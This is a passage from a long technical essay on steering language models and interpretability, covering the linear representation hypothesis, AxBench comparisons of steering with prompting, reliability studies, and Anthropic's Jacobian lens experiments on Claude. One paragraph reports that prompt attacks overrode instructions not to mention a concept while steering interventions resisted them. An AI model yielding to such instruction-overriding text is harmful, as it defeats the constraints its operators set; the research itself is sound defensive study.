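Hewitt's experiments count most heavily against the strong form of the linear hypothesis, which covers every concept. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished this from the weak form, which covers only some concepts. The essay concerns the research programme built around sparse autoencoders, which would suffer much more than steering if the strong form is false, because even a complete list of directions would omit or badly describe anything the model does not represent as a direction.

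Counterexamples can refute only the strong form, and one is enough. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but rejects the intermediate claim that linearity is common and stable enough for safety work to assume it without checking. Hewitt recommends testing each edit with demanding evaluations. The weak form is no reason to skip these evaluations, because it doesn't identify which concepts are linear. Even when a concept passes, the result covers only the edit strengths and contexts that the researchers tested.

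### Circles and onions

Some concepts take more than one direction to represent. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. To see what this means for editing, suppose Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and the days are evenly spaced, about 51 degrees apart, so that Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78).

A linear probe can still read the day. The dot product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for every other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. Hewitt therefore treats circles as a weak counterexample, because linear readout works even though the concept and its representation are both cyclic.

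Steering is harder, because moving forward by a day is a rotation, and no fixed vector can do that from every starting point. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Monday once gives Tuesday, and adding it twice gives a point outside the circle whose nearest day is Wednesday. The nearest day is still Wednesday however many more times one adds the vector, because the point moves in a straight line while the days lie on a circle. Halfway along a straight path from Monday to Thursday, the activation is also only 0.22 from the centre, where the days are hard to tell apart.

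One remedy is to steer along the curve. The interpretability company Goodfire did this for several tasks and found that the shape of a model's internal representation closely matched the shape of its behaviour. The same was true of a model that predicts the position of a car rolling up and down a hill. Goodfire points out that this match was not guaranteed, since a path through activation space could have produced a jumble of unrelated changes. The finding partly supports the linear view, because the model does organise these concepts in an orderly way that researchers can edit. However, the edit has to follow a curve, which researchers can't work out from a single direction.

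Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens, and found that some marked each token's position by the size of its vector instead of its direction. They called this an onion, because the network has to remove the largest layer to read the next. The last digit of a decimal number is stored in a similar way. The number determines the digit, but no linear function can compute it, because it goes from 9 back to 0 between, for example, 379 and 380. A linear probe can miss information stored like this even though the network uses it. Hewitt considers the onion a great counterexample to strong readings of the linear representation hypothesis, but wanted cases closer to large models and everyday steering. The onion result does not show that language models store sentiment or refusal this way.

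Refusal appears to need more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that it occupies cones of up to five dimensions, which is compatible with linear reading.

### A cylinder around each input

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to explain why steering is unreliable while still treating concepts as fixed directions. They drop only the assumption that the directions of independent concepts can all be at right angles to each other, which is impossible when there are more concepts than dimensions.

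This account defines a central axis for each input, which is the line from the model's current representation to one that would express the target concept fluently. Moving along this axis is the ideal way to steer that input. It usually changes several concepts, whose contributions add up to the total shift. Each contribution may have a component perpendicular to the axis, but these components must cancel because the total shift lies along the axis.

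For example, suppose the ideal shift for one input is (4, 0), the sum of (3, 2) from the target concept and (1, −2) from another concept. The second components cancel. In practice, a steering vector is an average over many inputs and will miss the ideal shift slightly, so let it be (4, 1). The extra 1 has the same sign as the target's second component, so it helps to elicit the target. For a second input, the ideal shift is also (4, 0), but it is the sum of (3, −2) from the target and (1, 2) from the other concept. The extra 1 now favours the other concept, which may delay or suppress the target.

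With more dimensions, the sideways error can point in many directions around the axis, which is why the model is a cylinder. Gao and colleagues summarise these directions in a plane and divide it into sectors where the error either helps or hinders. They prove that the axis and the steering vector are enough to predict the size of the error but not its sector, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. Two vectors at the same angle to the axis can therefore have different effects on the same input, and the same vector can succeed on one input and fail on another.

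Gao and colleagues report finding the predicted structure across 100 concepts, several models and several steering methods. That breadth is important because the hypothesis is hard to test on any single input. If nobody can infer the sector in advance, the hypothesis is consistent with steering either succeeding or failing. The derivation also uses an idealised space in which each point corresponds to a particular output, and a real layer's activations at best approximate that space.

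The cylindrical hypothesis and Hewitt's view both imply that one steering vector will not work equally well everywhere, but for different reasons. Under the cylindrical hypothesis, concepts are linear but overlap, so doubling a vector doubles its contribution to every concept in the mixture. On Hewitt's view, the doubled vector could represent something else entirely. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by holding the input fixed, varying the steering strength and measuring several concepts at once. If the concepts' proportions in the added mixture change with strength, overlap cannot be the whole explanation.

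## The view that steering should be judged by its record against other methods

The dispute about geometry matters less to someone who only wants a chatbot to stop flattering its users. They need an edit that works on nearly every input, and a reason to prefer it to adding a sentence to the prompt, which takes almost no effort. People who take the pragmatic view judge steering by how reliably it works and how it compares with other methods, and care about geometry only where it helps predict success. Hewitt reaches the same standard because of doubts about linearity, and urges researchers to "focus on what works best for controlling and monitoring models".

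In the first few years of steering research, hardly anyone compared steering with other methods. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, complained that most developers had tested their methods on their own datasets, where the methods did well, and had often skipped common benchmarks and the datasets of earlier papers. Readers can't use these results to rank the methods against each other, let alone against prompting.

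### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing comparison between steering and other methods for two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It covers two layers in each model, with 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts come from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder directions, and a typical one is "terms related to apple trees". The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which contain it.

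A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on three counts: whether the concept is present, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. For scores a, b and c this is

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

and it is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5. An answer that is full of apple trees and follows the instruction but is unreadable (2, 2 and 0) gets nothing, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. The harmonic mean therefore gives no credit for the usual failure of strong steering, in which the concept appears and the text falls apart.

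| Method | What it changes | Mean score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text of the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, by a trained edit in several directions | 0.741 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model's weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | The weights, by small trained additions | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along one averaged direction | 0.239 |
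| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along one dictionary direction | 0.165 |

If every answer either succeeded completely or failed outright, these figures would mean that prompting succeeded 45 per cent of the time, while the difference-in-means vector, the most common steering method, succeeded 12 per cent of the time. The same difference-in-means directions were among the best tools in AxBench for detecting whether a text contains a concept, so a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at producing it.

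The task does suit prompting, because developers train chat models to follow requests and "mention apple trees" is a request. The result provides less evidence about cases where a request doesn't work, for instance because a user is trying to talk the model out of its instructions.

### Closer to prompting

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) thought that the training objective limited how well steering worked. Steering vectors had mostly been trained to make sample answers containing the concept more probable. Their new method, RePS, uses two answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. It trains the vector so that adding it makes the model favour the answer with the concept, and projecting it out makes the model favour the other answer. The projection applies only to activations with a positive component along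 the vector.

RePS also gives extra weight to steered answers that the unedited model finds improbable. BiPO, an earlier method of this type, keeps the steered model close to its original behaviour, which is a drawback when the goal is an unlikely answer, such as one about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. On four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS outperformed the older training objective and came substantially closer to prompting, but prompting still performed better.

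Steering did better when the aim was to keep a concept out of the answers. Attacks in the prompt overrode instructions not to mention the concept, but RePS interventions resisted the same attacks. This is probably the best practical argument for steering in these results. A user can add text that overrides an instruction but has no access to the steering vector.

Choosing the strength of a steering vector adds computation that is easy to overlook. Researchers usually train a vector and then try several multipliers, which takes hundreds of sampled answers per vector. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train the strength α together with the direction v. The two are difficult to train together because the edit is their product, αv, so changing one alters the effect of changing the other. Based on an analysis of very wide networks, they set the two learning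 rates in inverse proportion. The rates still need tuning, but once for each layer of a model instead of once for each concept.

Their vectors also act on only a few tokens of the prompt. The model then writes its answer without further intervention, and the edit affects the answer only through attention to the altered tokens. These vectors therefore work more like a prompt than vectors applied to every token, which they outperformed on AxBench. Bao and colleagues also found that they gave a better balance between general ability and resistance to attack. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the effect could last through contexts of about a thousand tokens.

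### The same edit with a better vector

*Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, Hewitt's companion piece to the note on linearity, separates the form of an edit from its estimator. The form is what the edit does to an activation, such as adding αv, and the estimator is the procedure that picks v. If one estimator gives poor results, the form may still work with another.

In AxBench, difference in means and ReFT-r1 both steer along a single direction, but ReFT-r1 scored 0.543 and difference in means 0.239. Changing only how the direction is estimated closes nearly half the gap between difference in means and prompting. Hewitt prefers vectors trained by gradient descent, citing the companion piece, the RePS paper and a 2024 paper by Cao and colleagues, and adds that these vectors cause less crosstalk between behaviours.

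Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, found that averaging did best on most of their tasks. They compared it with classifier weights and with principal component analysis, which picks the direction along which the data vary most. Neither method uses the text the model writes after the edit, so the results are consistent with averaging being the best way to get a vector from activations alone but worse than training on the model's output.

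The data used to build a direction matter as well as the procedure. ZhiW and colleagues examined GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model and found that a direction built from short made-up texts worked substantially better than one built from the model's real attempts at problems, even though the real attempts might seem the better guide to the fault.

### An average that hides failures

All the scores so far are averages over many inputs. Suppose a researcher tests a vector v, meant to make a model agree with its user more often, on 100 questions, 60 about work and 40 about family. For each question, let g be the direction in which a small push most increases the model's preference for agreeing. Adding v changes that preference by about g·v.

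Let g be (2, 1) for the work questions and (−1, 2) for the family questions. The vector v = (1, 0) raises the preference by 2 on each work question and lowers it by 1 on each family question. The average change is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8

which looks like a success, although 40 per cent of the questions moved the wrong way. Doubling the strength doubles the average to 1.6, and it also doubles the harm on the family questions.

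Tan and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency in real models in their 2024 paper, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. As Braun recounts, reliability depended heavily on the behaviour, and some behaviours could not be steered at all. Vectors also worked less well when the prompts differed from those used to build them.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated why steering vectors are unreliable in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used contrastive activation addition on one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and tested it on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. They chose these sets because earlier work had found that steering worked well on some and badly on others. They compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven had a positive effect on average,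 but for each one the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended.

### Predicting which behaviours will steer

Braun measured the cosine similarity between each training pair's activation difference and the finished steering vector, and found that steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher cosine similarities.

If many differences are scaled to length one and the average cosine between two of them is c, their mean has length √c, and the average cosine between a single difference and the mean is also √c. If two differences typically have a cosine of 0.25, each has a cosine of about 0.5 with the vector. If they typically have a cosine of 0.04, each has a cosine of only 0.2 with the vector, which then leaves out most of what distinguishes the two answers in any one pair. Researchers can compute c before steering anything.

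The other predictor was how well the vector separates the two sets of training activations. Behaviours with better separation were easier to steer reliably. Separation can be measured as the gap between the sets' averages along the vector, divided by the spread of each set. If both sets are bell-shaped, a cut-off halfway between the averages sorts 69 per cent of the activations correctly when the gap is one standard deviation, and 93 per cent when it is three.

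The seven prompt styles produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that steered badly with one style also tended to steer badly with the others, so unlucky wording probably doesn't explain most failures. Braun concludes that adding a fixed vector is too simple an operation for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. The evidence is consistent with this conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the training differences would also point in inconsistent directions if the researcher had recorded them at a layer where the model represents the behaviour poorly. A different layer might then give a reliable vector.

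### From one model to thirty-six

A method that works on one model may fail on another. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues ran the widest test of this, but none of their three methods is difference-in-means steering, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

One of the methods, DoLa, compares the token probabilities that a model would give at an earlier layer with those at the last layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen. It adds no vector. Its developers had reported results only for the first Llama family. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the strictest score, DoLa raised Llama 7B from 26 to 32 per cent, but it made little difference to most of the others and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44 to 39. Part of the gain on Llama was an artefact of the original scoring, which had left out a normalisation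 step. Correcting this cut the improvement on another of the benchmark's measures from 23 points to 11.

The two remaining methods are meant to condense a set of worked examples into one vector. A model shown pairs such as "hot, cold" and "big, small" can then give the opposite of a new word. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is a whole activation recorded on one such prompt, and the researcher substitutes it for the activation at the same layer when the model processes a new word. If either method works, the model should do the task without seeing any examples.

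Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tried this on eleven simple tasks, including opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They counted how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the accuracy the model achieves with five examples in its prompt.

| Share of five-example accuracy | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
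| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The search covered every layer, up to 1,024 attention heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64. It more than doubled the number of combinations that got within 10 per cent of the target, so many of the failures came from bad settings. But in about a quarter of the combinations, no setting tried recovered half of the accuracy, and this count favours steering because it uses the best result found for each combination.

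The team looked for a cause in the models' designs, including the number of layers, vocabulary size and type of attention, but found no pattern. Training a model to follow instructions helped function vectors on average and hurt task vectors. Size may have mattered for task vectors, which worked decently on all seven tested models with 13 billion parameters or more. Results on a small model, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about large ones.

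### Steering as a search problem

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain this uneven record more hopefully in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*. Rank-1 steering is the familiar edit that adds a multiple of one vector. They argue that a useful vector often exists but works only at certain layers and strengths, which differ between concepts. They criticize AxBench and Braun's work for using the same layer for every concept, and so reporting many failures that a proper search would have avoided.

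The study covered 20 concepts, among them humour, sycophancy and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in three models with 2, 27 and 70 billion parameters. For each concept, combining five pairs of opposing instructions with 100 questions gave 500 activation differences at every layer. An automated search then used 50 trials to find the best layer and strength. In each trial the model answered 100 questions, and a judge model scored every answer for the concept and for coherence, so one search takes 5,000 answers and 10,000 judgements. Steering worked across a wide range of settings for some concepts, but for others it worked only in a narrow range and got worse quickly outside it.

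Most layers are not worth trying, and activations alone can indicate which ones are. Robertson and colleagues recorded the 500 differences at the last token of the prompt and calculated their average pairwise cosine at each layer. Layers with a high average were more often good places to steer. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest averages cut the mean number of trials needed to get within 5 per cent of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2. The quality of the final result barely changed overall, but it fell noticeably in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points out of 100 in the worst case.

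This is good evidence that a fixed layer makes steering look worse than it is, but weaker evidence that search is the only remaining problem. The score is the plain average of the concept and coherence ratings, so a perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the concept still gets 50 out of 100, whereas the harmonic mean used in AxBench would give it zero. The search and the final score also use the same 100 questions, which somewhat inflates the winning setting's score. And because the score is averaged over questions, a good result can hide reversals like those Tan and Braun found.

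Some of the study's results also point to a limit that searching won't remove. Robertson and colleagues define a concept's granularity as the average cosine between differences from the same question, divided by the average cosine between all differences. When granularity is high, the five pairs of instructions agree on a direction for any one question, but the direction changes from one question to the next. In the 27-billion-parameter model, granularity ranged from 0.73 for inventing facts to 1.18 for constantly citing books and news outlets.

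Searches took longer for concepts with higher granularity (a correlation of 0.44) and ended with lower scores (−0.46). Each correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so granularity predicts both only roughly. After a long search, low-granularity concepts matched or exceeded prompting, while high-granularity concepts stayed clearly below it. More trials should have closed that gap if good settings were merely hard to find.

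The variation in direction also seems to be more than noise from badly written instructions. On average, the question accounted for 42 per cent of it and the choice of instructions for 16 per cent, while the combination of the two accounted for the rest. If a concept's direction depended strongly on the question in one model, it tended to do so in the other two. Robertson and colleagues accept that this variation persists however one builds the average, and suggest using vectors that adapt to the context. In doing so, they concede a good deal to those who doubt that every concept has one direction.

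### A costly search or a missing direction

Even a thorough search over layers and strengths cannot show that no shared direction exists if it tests only averaged vectors. In the example of the 100 questions, the averaged vector v = (1, 0) failed on the family questions at every positive strength. But the vector (1, 1) raises the preference for agreeing by 3 on the work questions and by 1 on the family questions, so a shared direction existed and the averaged vector missed it. If g for the family questions were instead (−2, −1), exactly opposite to g for the work questions, any vector that helped one group would harm the other equally, and no vector at that layer would work for both.

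An experiment could distinguish these cases. A researcher would first train a separate vector for each group of questions and test it on new questions from the same group, to confirm that adding a vector can produce the behaviour at all. The researcher would then train a single vector on all the groups together, by gradient descent on the model's output, trying each layer in turn and letting the strength vary. If this shared vector works on new questions from every group, the earlier failure came from the search or estimation. If the separate vectors keep working but the shared one still fails on some groups, even with more data and longer training, then probably no single direction works for all of them. The scoring would have to count the inputs that move the wrong way, because an average could hide them.

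A shared vector could pass the test without being the model's own representation of the concept. Gradient descent can find vectors with effects that nobody would predict from a linear account, as it did in Hewitt's work. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour, provided the vector also works on the inputs the model will receive in use.

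## How much of a concept and of the computation one direction at one layer holds

A vector can steer a model well on every kind of input and still carry only a small part of what the model represents about a concept. Researchers usually report that part as a share, but "share" can mean several things, and the same direction can hold 1 per cent of a concept or all of it depending on which meaning is used.

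### Four meanings of share

The share of dimensions is the easiest measure to calculate. Qwen3-14B's hidden state has 5,120 dimensions at each layer, so one direction is 0.02 per cent of them. The share is the same for every direction, whether or not it is related to the concept.

Variance share is the fraction of the squared length or spread of activations that lies along the direction. The share of decodable information is how much a probe can learn about the concept from the direction alone, as a fraction of what it can learn from the whole activation. Causal share is the fraction of a measured behavioural effect that researchers can remove or reproduce by editing only that direction.

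A direction's variance share and causal share can differ by any amount. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's answer depends only on the second. The second number's variance share is 1/(100 + 1), or about 1 per cent, but its causal share is 100 per cent. Raising the first number's standard deviation to 100 cuts the second's variance share to about 0.01 per cent without changing the answer.

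The shares of a concept's decodable information held by different directions need not add up to 100 per cent. If two directions each carry a full copy of the concept, a probe can read all of it from either one. A direction's causal share can also depend on how it is measured. If later layers respond to whichever copy is present, the share is 0 when measured by removing one copy, which has no effect, and 100 per cent when measured by adding the concept along that direction, which reproduces the whole behaviour.

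There is no accepted way to measure what share of a model's total computation one direction does. Counting arithmetic operations doesn't help, because a matrix multiplication uses the same number for every direction. Adding up causal effects doesn't work either, because they depend on the task, and in a nonlinear network the effects of two separate edits may not add up to the effect of making both. A claim that one direction does 5 per cent of a model's computation therefore has no definite meaning until someone names a behaviour and an edit.

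### How a concept gets past an edit at one layer

Suppose a researcher projects out one direction at layer 20. The later layers receive only the residual streams that leave layer 20, one for each token. The edit removes one dimension out of thousands from some or all of these streams.

Other directions in the same streams may also carry the concept. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested this by deleting the direction for the concept that a prompt asked about. An ordinary Qwen model still gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time. Deleting an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer, so deleting the concept's direction did remove something relevant, but usually not enough to change the answer. The paper also tested Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times. After a deletion in the second pass alone, later passes restored a single direction but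 not a set of ten, so deleting one direction understates how much those layers carry.

Attention can also restore the concept by copying it from unedited tokens. In a paragraph about France, for example, the residual streams at "Paris", "Marseille" and "Loire" may all encode the concept of the country by layer 20.

An edit may also fail because the model has already used the concept by that layer. Anthropic's researchers showed this by having Claude Opus 4.5 calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps. They shifted its activations, one layer at a time, from those typical of one intermediate value to those typical of another. Changing the 21 altered the answer only at about 71 per cent of the network's depth, and changing the 42 only at about 79 per cent. Changing the final 49 worked only in the last few layers. Someone who edited the 21 at 90 per cent depth would see no effect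 and could wrongly conclude that the model never adds 4 and 17.

Finally, an edit at layer 20 doesn't change the lower layers. When the model generates its next token, layer 5 attends to the earlier tokens' unedited activations at layer 5, so the new token can pick up the concept there and carry it upwards in its own stream. Editing the new token at layer 20 as well removes the direction from that stream, but layers 6 to 19 may already have converted the concept into another form.

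Removing the direction for a word can have different effects at different depths, so a test at one depth can miss some of them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude read sentences that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. It then had to name either that concept or a different one of the same kind. Removing the concept's direction at 75 to 92 per cent of the model's depth made Claude less likely to say the word in both tasks. Removing it at 38 to 54 per cent barely affected Claude's ability to name the concept, but made it about five times as likely to say the word when it was supposed to name a different concept.

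### The Jacobian lens

That paper, which Anthropic published in July 2026, measures both the variance share and the causal share of the same directions. It finds them with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, its method of giving each token in the vocabulary a vector. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities: each entry gives how much one output number changes per unit of change in one input number. For a given layer, the researchers calculate how the activation at token t affects the final-layer activation at token t′, where t′ is the same token or a later one. They then average over tokens and prompts:

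J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

The averaging is meant to keep a concept's general tendency to make the model say something and to cancel effects specific to one text. The matrix W turns final activations into token scores, and the rows of WJ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token. A vector's dot product with an activation estimates how strongly that activation disposes the model to say the vector's token. The logit lens, an older method, leaves out J and applies W directly to activations from middle layers.

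The J-space part of an activation is the closest approximation to it that can be made by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. A comment on *a global workspace in language models* addresses some readers' confusion of the J-space with an ordinary subspace. There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so without the limit on how many are used, they could be combined to produce almost any activation, and projecting out the whole J-space would leave nothing.

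In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 vectors were typically active at once at the layers where J-lens readings make sense, roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way up the model. They never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. Anthropic, quoted by Viswanath, describes this as "less than a tenth of the overall activity" in Claude's internal processing, but a share of variance doesn't imply that the J-space does less than a tenth of the computation.

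There is a mathematical reason for the gap. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength of a direction in the lens is the product of three quantities:

strength = average size of effect × consistency across tokens × consistency across contexts

The product does not include variance, and they prove that a direction the lens selects can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of it. For example, take two directions whose effects are equally consistent across tokens. The first has an average effect of 10 and a consistency across contexts of 0.1, so its strength is proportional to 1. The second has an average effect of 3 and a consistency across contexts of 0.8, so its strength is proportional to 2.4. The lens ranks the second higher, although the first usually has a much larger effect. It therefore passes over directions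 whose effects depend heavily on context, which are the ones Hewitt expects networks to use.

High-variance directions can still affect the model's computation. In Qwen3-14B, Ostrow and colleagues found that small pushes along the directions of greatest variance, excluding the first five, had effects about as large as pushes along J-lens directions. The effects of the J-lens pushes were more consistent.

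Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, also treat the lens as a first approximation to an activation's causal effect on future words, and find that these effects are concentrated in few directions. Ostrow and colleagues object that this argument assumes normally distributed activations, whereas real ones contain a few values far larger than the rest. They also warn that an average Jacobian may resemble none of the Jacobians it averages, and in four open models the average did differ quite a bit from the individual ones.

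### Splitting a concept into two parts

To measure how much of a concept's vector lies in J-space, the Anthropic team first built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They recorded Claude's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

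This is a share of squared length, so it makes the part seem smaller than it is. If the whole vector has length 1, a part with 7 per cent of the squared length has length √0.07, or about 0.26, and the remainder has length √0.93, or about 0.96. These lengths add up to more than 1 because the two parts are roughly at right angles.

Some of the J-space's 7 per cent share of variance may be due to chance. Given 100,000 random directions in 5,120 dimensions, the 16 that best match a vector would capture nearly 5 per cent of its squared length. This is only a rough guide, because the number of dimensions Claude uses is not public and J-lens vectors are not random. Still, the variance share alone is poor evidence that the J-space is special. The evidence comes from what happens when researchers edit the parts inside and outside the J-space separately.

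In the first test, the model had to choose an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. The researchers swapped the item for another, such as soccer for rugby, along either the J-space part or the remainder. They counted the swap as a success if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers, and used only new items that had been outside the top ten.

The second test used questions with an unstated middle step. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", that step is "spider". Swapping the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. For each of 90 such questions, the team estimated a direction for the middle step from other prompts that implied the same thing, and split it as before. The J-space part had 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. In this test, a swap counted as a success only if the new answer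 ranked first.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Unspoken middle step |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The last row is a control for later layers reading the concept from the remainder and writing it back into the J-space. The researchers recorded how far the unedited model's activations extended along the relevant J-lens vectors, then repeated the swap with those values held fixed. The remainder's effect nearly vanished, so they concluded that even this effect had passed through the J-space.

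The clamp result is less conclusive in the naming test than it looks. The team applied the clamp at every layer, and near the output a J-lens vector is almost the same as the vector used to compute its word's score, so holding the value for "rugby" fixed there stops the model from saying "rugby" however the idea reached the output. The clamp also keeps restoring "soccer", which competes with the new item. The middle-step test largely avoids this problem because the clamped words describe the middle step, not the answer, so its fall from 28 to 6 per cent is better evidence of a route through the J-space.

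The 59 per cent comes from the naming test, where the researchers scaled all the edits to the same size, which enlarged the J-space part about 3.6 times as much as the remainder. The comparison therefore shows which part has more effect for its length, not how much each contributes at its natural size. None of these results is for one direction at one layer, because the J-space parts combine 16 or 25 vectors and the edits cover all tokens and many layers.

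Results for single words vary widely. In another experiment, the team replaced one word's J-lens vector with another's in 16 kinds of factual question, such as the capital or language of a country. The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At the original strength, swaps of country names succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps of number words never did. Swaps tended to fail when the original word's vector was only weakly present in the activation. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them along directions the lens doesn't find.

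### What Claude can do without the J-space

How much a direction affects a model's output also depends on the task, even when the text stays the same. Researchers gave Claude eight passages and replaced the J-lens vector for each passage's language with the vector for another language, such as French instead of Spanish. When asked to name the language, or a famous author who wrote in it, Claude answered for the new language on essentially every trial. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It could also still spot a French sentence inserted into a Spanish passage. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in all these tasks, but only some of the tasks depended on the Spanish vector.

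Counting characters gave a similar result. Claude can break lines to match the width of the lines above. Replacing the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the break, but it changed Claude's answer about the line's width from 46 to 65. The same information was available for both tasks, but the J-space controlled only the answer about width. An experiment that edited the J-space and measured only line breaks would have suggested that the J-space was irrelevant.

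To test the J-space as a whole, the team removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers. Stronger versions of the edit covered more layers. The team kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the edit wouldn't simply block its next word. They tested the edit on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 14 tasks.

Five tasks lost almost nothing even under the strongest version:

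- multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- picking the odd one out
- finding the answer to a question in a passage
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

On seven of the nine tasks, the edited Sonnet scored well below the smaller, unedited Claude Haiku 4.5: decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, multi-step reasoning, translating and writing sonnets. Its score on multi-step reasoning fell from near-perfect to near zero. The other two tasks used the same school mathematics problems, and Sonnet's performance held up much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

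Anthropic interprets the pattern as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing, but performance also fell on trivia questions, which mainly test recall. In the five tasks where performance held up, the model could choose from a few labels or options, or copy from the text, while in the seven where it fell, the model had to produce its own words. The edit may therefore have interfered with preparing words to say as well as with reasoning. It spared the ten most likely next tokens, but that would not protect a word the model planned to use a few tokens later. The mathematics problems are evidence against this explanation, because Claude was more robust to the edit when it wrote out the steps, even though it had to produce more words.

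The J-space's small share of the variance can thus be an unreliable guide to the effect of editing it. That tenth of the variance can determine the model's reports of what it is thinking, so a narrow edit can have a large effect. But the model still writes fluently and does much routine inference without the J-space, so a well-practised behaviour may continue after researchers remove every word for it that they can find.

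### How far to trust the lens

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation, replicated some of the findings on an open model. He considers the swaps of unspoken middle steps strong evidence that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. But he thinks the J-lens only approximates this memory, and that its errors matter more for editing than for reading. Removing a J-lens vector takes out only part of the concept, and strengthening the edit to compensate also amplifies whatever else the vector contains.

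Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B also weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. In Claude, swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the middle step is a separate stage. On some of the Qwen prompts, however, the two swaps worked about equally well. That leaves open whether the model represents France before Paris on those prompts, or has one general representation of France that contributes to both. Nanda also questions experiments that remove words, including evaluation-related ones, and then sample long answers, because the edit may mostly stop the model from writing those words.

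*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about reading and editing in a smaller model, Minerva-7B. In the layers where the J-lens should work best, it detected suppressed content in four prompts where the logit lens missed it, and there were no prompts where only the logit lens detected it. Four prompts is a small number, but the paper's editing experiments were even less convincing, and it recommends the J-lens mainly for diagnosis.

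A replication on GPT-2 failed. The J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 tested layers of the small version. In the medium version, it ranked the token higher at only 1 of 23 layers, and by a small margin. More data and different settings didn't help. Anthropic designed the J-lens for a different purpose and found that it was also worse at predicting Claude's next token, so this result alone isn't surprising. But on GPT-2 the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which is closer to its purpose. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and the test didn't edit any concepts, so the failure casts more doubt on using the lens in small models than on the experiments with Claude.

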